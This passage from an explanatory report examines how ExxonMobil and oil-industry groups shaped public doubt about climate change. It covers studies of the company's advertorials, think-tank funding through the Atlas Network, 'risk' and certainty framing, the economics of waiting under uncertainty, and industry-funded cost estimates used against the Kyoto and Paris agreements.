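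In April 1998 a team assembled by the American Petroleum Institute, including people from Exxon and the Marshall Institute, drafted a communications plan aimed at the media, policymakers and teachers. Dembicki quotes one of its tests of success: "victory will be achieved when average citizens understand uncertainties in climate science". Another was whether news coverage reflected "balance".

Both tests measure what an audience believes, regardless of what scientists find. A real research programme might have narrowed the uncertainty and made this victory harder to reach. The plan does not prove that anyone carried it out in full, but six months later Exxon was paying for seminars in Argentina along very similar lines.

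### What ExxonMobil told different audiences

ExxonMobil has long said that reporters "cherry-picked" its files, and in 2015 it challenged the public to read the documents and decide. Supran and Oreskes took up the challenge by collecting 187 documents from 1977 to 2014: internal files, academic papers, less formal publications such as speeches and reports, and advertorials from the New York Times. They recorded whether each document accepted or doubted that warming was real and human-caused, that it was serious, and that it was solvable.

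Doubt that was reasonable in 1985 might not be in 2000, so the two researchers made allowances for the date. They excused any doubt that the world was warming in documents up to 1990, and any doubt about the human role up to 1995, the years in which the IPCC reached its first conclusions on each point. One researcher coded every document. Both then coded the same random sample of 36, and their overall verdicts on human-caused warming agreed 89% of the time.

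| Type of document | Number | Took a position on human-caused warming | Of those, accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed papers | 72 | 47 | 83% |
| Internal files | 32 | 20 | 80% |
| Other publications | 47 | 35 | 66% |
| Advertorials | 36 | 26 | 12% |

Of the advertorials that took a position, 81% expressed only doubt. Nine of those appeared in 1997, the year of the Kyoto negotiations. Of all the advertorials, 64% expressed doubt that climate change could be solved, compared with 3% of the peer-reviewed papers. Twenty-four documents mentioned the risk that climate limits would leave fossil fuels unsold in the ground, but none of the advertorials did.

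The figure for internal files depends heavily on the allowance for early doubt. Without that allowance, just 17% of the files that took a position expressed acceptance of human-caused warming without doubt, while 61% expressed both acceptance and doubt, and 22% expressed only doubt. So Exxon's staff privately discussed warming as a probable danger, not a certain one, along with its uncertainties. In its advertorials, the company presented mainly the uncertainties.

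The advertorials could also reach millions of people, while half of the peer-reviewed papers had 21 citations or fewer, which suggests tens to hundreds of readers. Mobil ran an advertorial in the New York Times every Thursday from 1972 to 2001, at a discounted price of about $31,000 each in 2016 dollars, though most were about subjects other than climate.

At least one ExxonMobil advertorial was misleading in its facts as well as its emphasis. In 2000 the company illustrated "Unsettled Science" with a graph of past sea temperatures that made recent warming look like natural variation. The data, from the oceanographer Lloyd Keigwin, covered only the Sargasso Sea, in the western North Atlantic. Keigwin called the company's use of them "very misleading" and said no responsible scientist would generalise from that sea to the whole globe.

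To challenge the study, ExxonMobil hired Kimberly Neuendorf, a communications professor at Cleveland State University, to review it, and filed the review in a Texas court in 2018. Neuendorf objected that people who code documents should not know what the researchers hope to find, and that these coders "were as non-blind as could be imagined". Neuendorf called the result "unreliable, invalid, biased", as quoted in the Washington Free Beacon's *New Study Undermines Accusation ExxonMobil Tried to Mislead Public on Climate Change*. Legal Newsline added that one of the researchers had stated a view on the matter on Twitter in 2015, two years before the study came out.

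In 2020 Vijay Swarup, an ExxonMobil vice president, published further criticisms of the study in the journal that had printed it. He said the study blamed Exxon for statements Mobil had made before the two companies merged in 1999, and that it covered less than 3% of the available advertorials, using a selection compiled by Greenpeace (Inside Climate News' *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research* sets out both sides).

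In *Reply to Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’*, Supran and Oreskes (2020) answered that the sample was inevitably small because at most 4% of the advertorials took any position on climate. They added that Swarup had mentioned ExxonMobil's "request" for Neuendorf's review without disclosing that the company had paid for it. In an addendum the same year, they widened their search considerably and examined 1,448 advertisements. For the original period, 1989 to 2004, the share expressing only doubt fell from 81% to 72%. Over all years it was 51%, because the company had largely stopped questioning the human role in climate change by 2009.

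Swarup's point about the merger was partly valid. Before 1999 the advertorials came from Mobil, while the internal files came mostly from Exxon, so the original comparison was partly between one company's public claims and another's private knowledge. The addendum largely corrects this problem. Of the 16 post-merger advertorials that took a position between 2000 and 2004, 12 expressed doubt. Mobil also had good information of its own. A 1983 status report warned its managers that concern about the greenhouse effect might lead to "restrictions on fossil fuel and land use", and from 1991 its foundation gave $25,000 a year to climate modelling at Columbia University.

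Neuendorf's objection still applies, since Supran and Oreskes coded the new advertorials themselves and eight assistants only sorted the advertisements for relevance. But that kind of bias could hardly produce a gap as wide as 83% against 12%, and they published the quotations behind their coding, so sceptics can check them. The researchers also accept part of ExxonMobil's defence, having found that the company contributed to climate science and did not suppress it.

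### Counting the money

Funding for think tanks is harder to trace than advertorials, which carry the company's name. In *Institutionalizing delay* (2013), the sociologist Robert Brulle used US tax records to study the think tanks, advocacy groups and trade associations that oppose action on climate, which he called the "climate change counter-movement". He first listed 118 such organisations and traced grants to them from 140 foundations, according to Drexel University's *Not Just the Koch Brothers*. He also had income data for 91 of the organisations, covering 2003 to 2010.

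Scientific American's *How Money Changes Climate Debate* reported that the groups together took in just over $900 million a year on average. This was the organisations' entire income, though some press accounts reported it as nearly a billion dollars a year spent on fighting climate action. The groups include the Heritage Foundation and the American Enterprise Institute, which also work on taxes, defence, health care and many other subjects. If a think tank takes in $80 million and employs four climate specialists among 250 staff, the whole $80 million is included in Brulle's total. Tax filings show what an organisation receives, but generally not how much it spends on each subject. The $900 million therefore indicates how large and well established these organisations were, and is only a very loose upper limit on what they spent on climate.

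Brulle also found that much of the money was untraceable. Foundations linked to the Koch family and to ExxonMobil were visible donors from 2003 to 2007, but their traceable giving then declined. According to Nonprofit Quarterly, much of the movement's funding came through intermediaries that keep their donors' names private. A donor gives to such a fund, the fund makes a grant to a think tank, and the public record shows only the fund's name. Donors may want privacy for ordinary reasons, but outsiders then cannot tell whether a company that has publicly stopped supporting a group is still paying it by another route.

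In *Corporate funding and ideological polarization about climate change* (2016), the sociologist Justin Farrell examined whether corporate funding was linked to a particular message. Farrell used software to identify themes in more than 40,000 texts that 164 organisations in the counter-movement had produced between 1993 and 2013. Organisations with corporate funding, measured by gifts from ExxonMobil and the Koch family foundations, were more likely to have produced polarising texts. Their choice of themes also changed differently over time from that of the other groups. Donors may have shaped the message, but they may also have picked groups that already wrote what they liked.

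### Exxon's cheques to the Atlas Network

DeSmog has obtained hundreds of pages of documents from the Atlas Network, a US organisation that supports free-market think tanks around the world and now has more than 500 partners. In 1997 an Exxon executive, William Hale, wrote to Atlas that the company wanted to nurture such think tanks abroad. Dembicki reports that Hale offered up to $50,000 for "international groups which have the ability to influence government policies". Atlas told Exxon that investing in its work was vital to "continued strong returns to Exxon's investors".

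Exxon sent the $50,000 in March 1998. Governments were due to meet in Buenos Aires that November for COP4, their first climate conference since Kyoto. Atlas asked for more money to fly in Patrick Michaels and arrange meetings with ministers, editors and business leaders. Exxon posted a further $15,000 on 6 October and wrote in the accompanying letter that it hoped for better understanding of the "negative consequences" of the Kyoto Protocol for Latin America.

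Six of Atlas's Latin American partners then held seminars and briefings in five Argentine cities. Atlas reported back that several hundred people attended and that the events led to eight television and radio appearances, more than twelve articles and nineteen interviews. Atlas had also planned to hand out a Spanish translation of a booklet by Fred Singer, who wrote that there was "no significant scientific support" for a global threat from warming. A partner in Beijing translated the booklet into Chinese.

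In February 2000 Hale told Atlas that Exxon's aim was "to help, but not be known for its help", because Hale believed that this made the groups it funded more effective. Atlas told companies in one brochure that giving to think tanks through Atlas would "inject an added measure of independence and credibility into the studies". DeSmog's *‘A Valuable And Generous Ally’* (2024) found that Atlas had passed ExxonMobil money to think tanks in Nigeria, Kenya, Bangladesh and India in grants of $2,500 to $6,000. Some of these recipients evidently didn't know the source of the money, since in January 2004 Brad Lips, then an Atlas executive and now its head, promised ExxonMobil that he would tell them in future.

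In 2000, while the IPCC was preparing its third major report, Atlas proposed a campaign to make officials and journalists aware that the science was "far from settled". It offered to measure success by website visits, published opinion pieces, talk show appearances and invitations to congressional hearings. The ExxonMobil Foundation sent it $65,000 to support "scientific evaluation" of the draft report, among others. ExxonMobil already had an expert who could have told it what the draft got right and wrong. Its chief climate scientist, Haroon Kheshgi, co-authored several of the report's chapters and its summary for policymakers.

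Atlas returned that cheque within two weeks, citing "unanticipated circumstances", and DeSmog could not establish whether any of the campaign went ahead. In a memo the same month, Lips worried that donors were steering the organisation. Lips wrote that its old process had been to "write a proposal for ExxonMobile [sic] and then label it our Environment Program". The prospect of ExxonMobil's money helped to decide what Atlas did, at least for this programme, although Atlas had opposed environmental regulation on principle all along.

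The payments itemised in the two investigations were small, totalling $195,000 between 1998 and 2005, excluding the returned cheque. That would have bought roughly eight advertorials in the New York Times. Atlas told Exxon that even small investments could produce substantial results in developing countries, where its partners already knew the ministers and editors. But the figures for attendance and press coverage are Atlas's own, and it had good reason to try to impress a donor.

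Atlas says that ExxonMobil was "never an important donor" and has given it nothing for nearly two decades. Lips told l'Observatoire des multinationales, DeSmog's French partner in the 2024 investigation, that the donations reflected what Atlas's leaders believed at the time, that overzealous regulation would hold back living standards in poorer countries. Atlas's leaders may well have believed this, but that doesn't change why Exxon wanted the message spread, or why it preferred that nobody connect it with Atlas.

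ExxonMobil announced in 2008 that it would stop supporting several policy groups because their position on climate change had become a distraction, but it did not drop all of them. Supran and Oreskes record that it funded the American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts model laws for state politicians, until 2018. In 2020 it was still funding the National Black Chamber of Commerce, which maintained that "no sound science" supported claims of global warming. ExxonMobil was therefore willing to support organisations that spread doubt about climate change, though these gifts do not prove that it was paying for that doubt, because both groups work on many other issues.

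The evidence for more recent years is weaker. In September 2025, two months before the COP30 climate conference in Brazil, the Danish writer Bjørn Lomborg warned on the sidelines of a free-market conference in São Paulo that badly implemented climate policy could "destroy economic growth". Dembicki found that Atlas was one of the event's main sponsors. Atlas replied that it had not convened any of Lomborg's meetings and took no position on COP30. Dembicki's investigation does not show that oil money funded the visit, and Lomborg's warning was about the cost of climate policy, not about whether people are warming the planet.

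## How was the language of risk and uncertainty used to argue for waiting?

In 1980 Mobil complained in one of its newspaper columns that the United States had caught "Chicken Little Syndrome". Hardly a day passed, it wrote, without a fresh peril such as "cancerous sunshine". Mobil argued that a "risk-free society" was impossible because everything people do involves some risk, and that a country that always avoided risk would stagnate. An insurer also assumes that risk is unavoidable, but advises people to pay something now because nobody can rule out a fire. Mobil and the insurer both use risk framing, but they disagree about how much people should give up today to avoid a possible harm.

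*Rhetoric and frame analysis of ExxonMobil's climate change communications* (Supran and Oreskes, 2021) treats the column as an early case of Mobil telling the public which risks were reasonable. Twenty years later, "risk" had become ExxonMobil's standard word for warming.

### From "science" to "risk"

The two researchers had already read and coded ExxonMobil's documents by hand. This time they used software to compare the wording of 180 texts: 32 internal files, 72 peer-reviewed papers and the 76 New York Times advertorials from 1972 to 2009 that took a position on climate change.

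The researchers gave each word a frequency score, which is the share of its uses that fall in one of two sets of texts, after adjusting for length. A score of 0.5 means the word is equally common in both. "Risk" and "risks" together scored 0.94 in a comparison of ExxonMobil's advertorials with those Mobil published before the 1999 merger. Because a rare word can get an extreme score by chance, the researchers also calculated how surprising each difference would be if the word were equally common in both sets.

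Mobil's advertorials used "risk" or "risks" three times, and only one of those uses was about warming. ExxonMobil's advertorials used the words 46 times, about once each and ten times as often as an average New York Times article. The rates below are the study's counts divided by the length of each set of texts.

| Uses per 10,000 words | Mobil advertorials | ExxonMobil advertorials | Internal files | Peer-reviewed papers |
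|---|---|---|---|---|
| "risk(s)" | 2 | 26 | 1 | 4 |
| "demand" | 5 | 18 | 3 | 6 |
| "CO2" or "carbon dioxide" | 65 | 18 | 151 | 72 |

The word most closely associated with "climate change" and "global warming" was "science" in Mobil's advertorials and "risk" in ExxonMobil's. The advertorials also attributed emissions to the public's need for energy, as in Mobil's 1999 statement that "growing demand will boost CO2 emissions". They contain the phrase "fossil fuel" nine times, while Exxon's internal files, which are about twice as long in total, contain it 144 times.

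Supran and Oreskes argue that the word "risk" let the company acknowledge a potential harm without saying whether it had begun, because the word combines a harm with a chance. Cigarette makers had used the word the same way. In 1996 an R. J. Reynolds training manual told new employees to describe smoking to reporters as "a risk factor" but "not a proven cause".

This wording could also help a company in court. A company can use it without admitting that its product does harm, because it is mild, and later cite it as evidence that the public had been warned. In 2001 ExxonMobil told readers that "most people acknowledge" human-induced climate change as a long-term risk. Emphasizing demand can also help in court. In 2018 a Chevron lawyer blamed emissions on "the way people are living their lives" while defending five oil companies against Californian cities that wanted compensation for climate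 damage. The judge dismissed the case, asking whether it would be fair to blame those who had "supplied what we demanded".

This language could have a more innocent explanation. Scientists, insurers and regulators all talk about climate risk, and future damage is a risk. People burn fuel because they want heat and transport. Advertisements use fewer technical terms than laboratory memos, so some of the gap between the columns in the table reflects the kind of document. The comparison over time is also between Mobil's writers and those of a merged company, who may have had a different style. Supran and Oreskes themselves accept that "risk" is ordinary usage, that a company can use it correctly and that it doesn't necessarily imply an intent to deny or delay.

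The way the company used the word "risk" is better evidence than word counts, which can't settle which explanation is right. It wrote of the "risk" of warming in 1989 and 2000, alongside open doubt about the science, and used almost the same terms in 2009 without the doubt, so a reader couldn't have told from the phrase what the company believed.

An exchange in ExxonMobil's 2005 corporate citizenship report is the hardest example to explain as innocent. A member of the public asked why the company wouldn't recognise that climate change was real. ExxonMobil replied that it "recognizes the risk of climate change and its potential impact". The reply avoided the question by calling climate change a risk, when thermometers had already recorded decades of warming.

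### The risk to ExxonMobil

Shareholders also worry about climate risk, usually meaning the risk to their own money. In early 2014 two investor groups, Arjuna Capital and As You Sow, pressed ExxonMobil on whether emissions limits would leave some of its reserves unsaleable, or "stranded". The company agreed to publish an answer after investors agreed to withdraw two shareholder resolutions, according to We Mean Business Coalition's *Exxon Mobil dismisses a low carbon future*.

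ExxonMobil published *Energy and Carbon*, subtitled "Managing the Risks", on 31 March 2014, coincidentally the same day the IPCC published a major report on the dangers of warming. Crooks (2014) reported in *Exxon Warns Global Warming Targets 'Unlikely' to be Met* that the company accepted that CO2 from fossil fuels was raising temperatures, but wanted the threat weighed against other goals, such as energy for developing countries.

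ExxonMobil argued that none of its reserves would be stranded, because governments were "highly unlikely" to impose the costs of holding warming to 2°C. It said the world would need 35% more energy in 2040 than in 2010. Meeting the 2°C limit would mean cutting emissions by about 80%, which would require a carbon price of more than $200 a ton by 2050, compared with $8 to $10 for European permits when it made this argument. An average American family would be paying almost $2,350 a year extra by 2030. LSU Law's *Exxon to world you will never fix climate change* (2014) summarised this as a bet that the world's political system would not agree on controls in time to affect production.

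ExxonMobil required investment proposals to include, where appropriate, a "proxy cost" of carbon, which was its estimate of what climate policies might cost its own projects. The proxy cost approached $80 a ton in some countries. ExxonMobil declined to use the "social cost of carbon", economists' estimate of the harm that an extra ton of CO2 does to everyone, because it involved "subjective speculation on future climate impacts".

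The company also said that it didn't forecast CO2 concentrations or temperatures, because the data needed were "well beyond our company's ability to reasonably measure or verify". Exxon had circulated such a forecast among its managers in 1982, and company scientists had published temperature projections as late as 2003. The company did compare the emissions it expected with the IPCC's scenarios, and the closest was a middle path that the IPCC thought more likely than not to exceed 2°C. ExxonMobil estimated what strict limits would cost a family, but didn't estimate the cost of the warming it was planning for.

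In fairness to ExxonMobil, its shareholders had asked about financial risk, and its central forecast has held up so far. Governments have not imposed anything like a worldwide carbon price of $200 a ton, and fossil fuel emissions are higher in 2026 than they were in 2014. But ExxonMobil had spent years trying to influence the climate policy it was forecasting, including by opposing the Kyoto treaty, although by 2014 it said it preferred a carbon tax that returned the revenue to the public.

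Critics also thought the forecast was too narrow. Carbon Tracker, a think tank that studies the financial risks of fossil fuels, warned that continued spending on expensive, high-carbon projects could reduce future returns. Argus Media's *ExxonMobil underestimates CO2 risks* reported the think tank's complaint that ExxonMobil defined stranded assets too narrowly. Suppose an oil sands project needs a price of $90 a barrel to make a reasonable profit, and cheaper alternatives push the price down to $60. The company may still pump the oil, so the reserve isn't stranded by ExxonMobil's definition, but its shareholders have lost money.

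US rules allowed ExxonMobil to publish estimates of how its reserves would change at different oil prices. It refused, partly because future prices were so uncertain that the estimates might mislead investors. Yet it was "confident" that none of its reserves would ever be stranded, even though whether a reserve is worth producing depends on the price. Its best defence was that it expected to produce its existing reserves within 16 years on average, before the strictest limits were likely. That defence is weaker for the new fields it was still spending money to find.

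### Demands for certainty

A company can also argue for delay without forecasting anything, by insisting that governments wait for proof before they act. Freudenburg, Gramling and Davidson (2008), in *Scientific Certainty Argumentation Methods (SCAMs)*, treat this as a political tactic. They start from the philosopher Karl Popper's point that science can disprove a theory but never prove it true. Most findings are also matters of probability. If an agency may not regulate a product until the evidence is unambiguous, the manufacturer can keep selling it while research continues, often for decades, without proposing a rival theory or disputing any measurements.

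Freudenburg, in *SCAMming environmental policy*, describes two US government decisions from consecutive days in December 2004. First, a task force said it "could not be sure" that prescription drugs imported from Canada would be safe, and recommended keeping the imports illegal. The next day, the US Forest Service decided it could not be sure that logging would harm the environment, so it dropped a requirement for environmental impact statements on its forest plans.

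Both agencies lacked certainty, but one kept a ban and the other removed a safeguard. Each decision depended on what the agency thought should happen without proof. In climate policy, companies can usually keep selling fuel until somebody makes the case for stopping them.

It is reasonable to ask for evidence before accepting a costly rule. The dispute is over how much to require, which depends on the harm done by acting unnecessarily and by waiting too long. If a measure costs 10 and would prevent a harm of 40, its expected benefit exceeds its cost once the probability of the harm is above 25%. Someone who won't act until the probability reaches 99% is in effect treating the harm as barely larger than the cost of preventing it.

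Demanding proof of safety can be just as unreasonable. Some versions of the "precautionary principle" would stop any activity until its supporters showed it was harmless. Critics point out that precautions have their own dangers. For example, replacing coal with nuclear power cuts CO2 emissions, but nobody can prove that a reactor will never have an accident.

Freudenburg and two co-authors thought calls for more evidence were used as a tactic more widely than people had recognised. But their survey was exploratory and covered controversies other researchers had already documented, so it can't show how often such calls are merely a tactic.

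### Why uncertainty can make the expected harm larger

*Scientific uncertainty and climate change* (Lewandowsky, Risbey and colleagues, 2014) tested the inference that uncertainty about warming is a reason to do less, which many people would draw even if they accept that certainty is impossible. It points out that continuing to emit is itself a decision, and that people need to compare its consequences with those of cutting emissions. People who cite uncertainty as a comfort are usually thinking of the chance that warming will be milder than expected, but it could equally be worse.

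Unpleasant surprises matter more if damage accelerates as the world warms, as economic models generally assume. Suppose that damage grows with the square of warming, so that 2°C does four units of damage and 4°C does sixteen. If the world is certain to warm by 3°C, the damage is 9. If warming is equally likely to be 2°C or 4°C, the average is still 3°C, but the expected damage is the average of 4 and 16, which is 10. If it is equally likely to be 1°C or 5°C, the expected damage is the average of 1 and 25, or 13. In general,

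expected damage = (mean warming)² + (standard deviation)².

The standard deviation, which measures how widely the possible outcomes spread around the mean, is 1°C in the first uncertain case and 2°C in the second. The general rule, called Jensen's inequality, applies to any damage curve that gets steeper as warming increases, not only to curves based on the square of warming. With one formula that Nordhaus has favoured (0.0035 × warming² − 0.0045 × warming), raising the standard deviation from 1°C to 2°C increases expected damage by about half.

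Lewandowsky and colleagues ran simulations for a doubling of CO2, keeping the average warming at about 3°C. They used a lopsided distribution, in which very high warming was more likely than equally extreme low warming. When they raised the standard deviation from 0.5°C to 2.5°C, the chance of more than 5°C of warming rose from 0.06% to 14.5%, and the chance of less than 2°C also rose, to 42.5%. The average damage rose from 9.27 to 14.83 units because the mild outcomes were not mild enough to offset the severe ones. A person who counted only the likelihood of a mild outcome would still have found the wider spread reassuring.

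They found a similar pattern for flood defences, without assuming anything about economic damage. If engineers are certain the sea will rise by half a metre, raising a dike by half a metre keeps the risk of flooding the same. If the expected rise is still half a metre but has a standard deviation of 0.36 metres, they must raise the dike by about a metre to keep the risk the same.

The researchers argue that even if economists discount future harm heavily, this is unlikely to reverse the conclusion. A climate that is more sensitive to CO2 also tends to warm faster, so the larger damages would generally arrive sooner.

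The argument depends on keeping the average fixed. A sceptic who thinks climate models exaggerate warming is disputing the average. If that person is right and the average is 2°C, even a standard deviation of 2°C gives an expected damage of only 8. The result would also fail if damage stopped accelerating at high temperatures. But someone who accepts the usual estimate of warming and the usual damage curve can't cite uncertainty about the amount of warming as a reason to worry less.

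### The best case for waiting

A more sophisticated argument for delay is consistent with all of this. A government may soon know more, and it can't recover money spent on a problem that turns out to be harmless. Economists say that waiting has an "option value" because it keeps the choice open until better information arrives.

Suppose that acting now costs 10. If the government waits, it will learn whether action was needed, and the odds are even. If action turns out to be unnecessary, the government has saved the 10. If it is necessary, the government pays 10 and also suffers some additional harm, L, that became locked in during the delay. The expected cost of waiting is therefore

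½ × 0 + ½ × (10 + L) = 5 + L/2,

which is less than 10 only if L is below 10. So waiting is the better choice if the delay does less harm than acting would cost.

The case for waiting depends heavily on the odds that action is needed. If there is an 80% chance, waiting is better only if L is below 2.5, but at 25% it is better for any L below 30. Falling technology costs strengthen the case. At even odds, if acting later would cost 8 instead of 10, waiting is better for any L below 12. Being able to recover some of the money weakens the case. If the government could get back 4 of its 10 when action proved unnecessary, acting now would cost 8 on average at even odds, and waiting would be better only if L were below 6. A delay that brings no new information has no option value.

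Mobil made an informal version of this argument in 1997, when it proposed a "fact-finding period" during which governments should encourage voluntary cuts. The idea was sound in principle, but a government that followed it would also need to decide what finding would end the period and estimate how much irreversible harm waiting would cause. Exxon staff had warned managers in 1982 that the effects of warming might be irreversible by the time anyone could measure them, which implies that this harm could be large.

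Economists had already modelled cases in which lasting damage was a reason to act sooner. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) describes work from 1974 by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately by Claude Henry. If pollution is permanent and its harm uncertain, society should pollute less now, because it can always emit more later but can't take the pollution back. In a 1992 model by Charles Kolstad, faster learning led to lower initial emissions if the spending on cuts was recoverable. If some of that spending was irrecoverable, uncertainty could raise or lower the best level of emissions.

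Pindyck modelled a government that can pay a fixed, unrecoverable sum to end emissions of a pollutant that builds up in the air. The harm done by each unit of pollution changes unpredictably over time, and the government acts when it reaches some trigger level. If the future were certain, the trigger would be the point at which preventing one more unit of emissions cost the same as the harm it would do. Uncertainty multiplies that trigger by

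γ ÷ (γ − 1),

where γ is a number greater than 1 that falls as the harm becomes less predictable. With a discount rate of 4%, no overall trend and a volatility of 20% a year, γ is 2. The government should then wait until the harm is twice as great as an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits would require.

Lewandowsky and colleagues asked how uncertainty affects the harm from unabated emissions, while Pindyck asked when to start cutting them. Their results are compatible because uncertainty can raise the expected harm and also make it more valuable to learn before spending. Pindyck's basic model also leaves out accelerating damage, since it assumes that harm rises in proportion to the amount of pollution. A longer-lasting pollutant, such as CO2, lowers the trigger for cutting emissions.

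Later work has not settled which effect is stronger in climate policy. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, describes a tension between emitting less to avoid lasting damage and investing less to avoid wasting money. *Option values and the timing of climate policy* (2003), a working paper from the Norwegian research centre CICERO, also finds that irreversible warming raises the value of early action, while irreversible investment in cutting emissions lowers it. In the more recent *What We Know and Don't Know About Climate Change*, Pindyck still considers the net effect of the two irreversibilities ambiguous, but adds that early cuts have insurance value because they protect against a possible catastrophe.

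A fossil fuel company can make a respectable economic argument for delay, but only if it presents both sides. The cost of closing a coal plant early may be irrecoverable, but so is the cost of building a new one, and the new plant's owner will have a reason to resist limits on emissions for decades. ExxonMobil planned to invest $39.8 billion in 2014 alone. Waiting allows both such investments and CO2 to accumulate.

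In a 2000 advertorial, ExxonMobil endorsed "prudent measures such as conservation" but opposed regulations that "may prove wasteful or counterproductive". This fairly describes the risk of acting too soon, but Supran and Oreskes found that the company's advertorials contained almost nothing about how serious warming could be and never mentioned a carbon budget. Readers who relied on them would have learned little about the risk of acting too late.

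## How were cost estimates and other countries' emissions used against climate treaties and laws?

People who accept the science of global warming can still oppose a climate treaty because they think that it would cost too much or that other countries won't cut their emissions. American opponents of emissions limits have made both objections since the early 1990s. The oil industry paid for many of the estimates used to argue that limits cost too much.

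### The American Petroleum Institute's economists

In *Weaponizing economics*, Franta (2021) traced many of those figures to a small group of economists at Charles River Associates, a consulting firm. In 1991 the API commissioned one of them, David Montgomery, to estimate the cost of cutting US CO2 emissions by 20%. Montgomery concluded that the cut would require a carbon tax of $200 a ton and shrink national output by 1.7% by 2020. He also claimed, with little evidence, that preventing warming would bring no economic benefit before 2100.

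The tax estimate was not extreme for its time. The US Department of Energy, under a president who opposed emissions cuts, put the tax for a similar cut at $500 a ton. But the API was not fully open about the source of its estimate. In a 1992 letter to the New York Times, its executive vice president, William O'Keefe, called Charles River Associates "an economics research organization" and didn't mention that the API had paid for the study. In the same letter, he cited the Marshall Institute to argue that the sun was the main influence on the climate.

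The next year the API hired Montgomery, through another firm, to study President Clinton's proposed energy tax. Montgomery estimated that the tax would eliminate nearly 400,000 jobs by 1998. At the press conference, someone asked whether this was an independent study that would stand peer review or one designed to meet the client's expectations. "It was certainly the first," Montgomery replied. The tax failed in the Senate.

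Members of Congress kept quoting Charles River Associates for two decades, including against the 2009 cap-and-trade bill. In 2013 Senator James Inhofe called it a credible group that, to his knowledge, nobody had challenged, although a report for an environmental group had challenged it in 2005. Franta, who has advised on lawsuits over climate change, argues that the firm played a key role in defeating these policies. The records show who paid for the numbers and who repeated them, but not how many votes they changed, since a senator from a coal state already had reasons to vote no.

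### What the Kyoto study counted

In 1997 the API paid Montgomery, Paul Bernstein and Thomas Rutherford to estimate what the planned Kyoto treaty would cost. Their method had four steps:

1. Forecast emissions without a treaty. They expected emissions in the industrialised countries to grow by about 60% by 2030.
2. Subtract the emissions a treaty would allow. In the milder of their two cases, countries returned to 1990 levels by 2010 and stayed there.
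3. Work out how far energy prices would have to rise to close the gap, based on how readily people and businesses had responded to prices in the past.
4. Translate the higher prices into lost output, jobs and trade.

They arrived at a price of $200 to $350 per ton of carbon in 2010, rising to between $430 and $580 in 2030. (A ton of carbon makes about 3.7 tons of CO2, so $200 per ton of carbon is about $55 per ton of CO2.)

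The third step greatly raised the estimated cost. The economists assumed that countries would cut emissions mainly by using less energy, and hardly at all by switching to cleaner sources. Clean energy came in only once prices were very high, because they assumed it would always cost six times as much as fossil energy. In their optimistic version it cost four times as much. Assuming a permanent gap was bold in a model that looked decades ahead, though few forecasters in 1997 foresaw how cheap solar power would become.

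They also put no value on the warming a treaty would prevent, or on cleaner air. In a 2017 interview with Franta, Bernstein defended the cost estimates as sound but regretted that "our analysis just talked about the costs". In Bernstein's view, such models can show which of two policies reaches a target more cheaply, but not whether the target is worth having. Bernstein also pointed out that other groups, including one at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used similar methods. Fossil fuel companies also helped to fund that group.

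After governments agreed to the protocol, the API commissioned another study from Montgomery and Bernstein. They put the cost to the United States at $100 billion a year, ten times the Clinton administration's estimate. The administration had assumed that American companies could meet much of their target by buying cheap emissions permits from abroad, which was far from certain. Readers who saw only one of the estimates couldn't tell how much depended on that assumption.

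### "It's not global and it won't work"

In 1995 governments agreed that the next round of binding cuts would apply only to industrialised countries. American senators of both parties disliked this, and on 25 July 1997 they passed the U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997), known as the Byrd–Hagel resolution. It advised the president not to sign a treaty that would seriously harm the US economy, or that would bind rich countries without also setting "new specific scheduled commitments" for developing countries in the same period. The U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress* (1997) records 95 votes in favour and none against.

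Senators backed the resolution for different reasons, as shown by the debate printed in the Congressional Record's *Expressing Sense of Senate Regarding U.N. Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997), so the vote doesn't prove that the whole Senate rejected climate action, as people often claim. Chuck Hagel of Nebraska said the science was unclear and the need for a treaty questionable. His co-sponsor, Robert Byrd of West Virginia, a coal state, thought people were probably warming the climate. He wanted every country to start cutting emissions at once, though he would have let poorer countries begin with modest commitments. John Kerry, who also voted yes, said the resolution was about negotiating tactics and how to reduce emissions rather than whether to.

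Hagel cited Charles River Associates without naming its client, and seems to have misreported its results. He told the Senate that holding emissions at 1990 levels would reduce economic growth by 1% a year, rising to 3%. According to a Mobil advertorial about the study, output would be $105 billion lower in 2010, an amount equal to a little over 1% of the American economy in 1997. By contrast, an economy that grows one percentage point more slowly every year for twenty years ends up about 18% smaller than it otherwise would have been. Hagel also said he opposed all emissions trading, though trading was the main way to make the treaty cheaper.

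Industry groups spent $13 million on an advertising campaign, the Global Climate Information Project, which ran mostly after the vote. The Climate Investigations Center's *Global Climate Information Project ClimateFacts.org 1997 TV Ads* preserves the campaign's scripts and website. In one advertisement, a man filling his tank hears that petrol could go up by fifty cents a gallon while China, India and Mexico are exempt. In another, a hand cuts most of the other countries out of a map of the world. Both end with the line "It's not global and it won't work."

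The first advertisement also warned that the treaty would force the country to cut energy use by over 20%. That cut was measured from the energy use forecast for 2010, not from what Americans used at the time, and the advertisement treated a cut in emissions as a cut in energy use.

The sponsors shown on screen included carmakers, farmers, carpenters and a seniors' group. The API appeared only in the longer list on the website, which also described Charles River Associates as "independent". Rick Claussen, who designed the advertisements, said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Global Warming Confusion* that if there was a problem, everybody wanted to do what they could. But the website suggested that the sun might explain most of the warming.

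Unions had their own reasons to join. The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, feared that companies would close mines and mills at home and build new ones in countries without emissions limits. It also objected that energy taxes fall hardest on the poor.

The Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol but would not send it to the Senate until developing countries also made commitments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Global Climate Change Treaty*. President George W. Bush abandoned the protocol in 2001, citing the cost.

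### What the Paris study counted

When President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, he said the agreement would cost 6.5 million jobs and $7,000 a year per household by 2040. The figures came from *Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Regulations On the Industrial Sector* (Bernstein, Montgomery and colleagues, 2017). Bernstein and Montgomery, who had worked on the API's 1997 estimates, had moved to another consulting firm, NERA, and their client was now the American Council for Capital Formation, a business-backed group. Eule (2017), of the US Chamber of Commerce, promoted the results and acknowledged that the Chamber's energy institute had supported the work.

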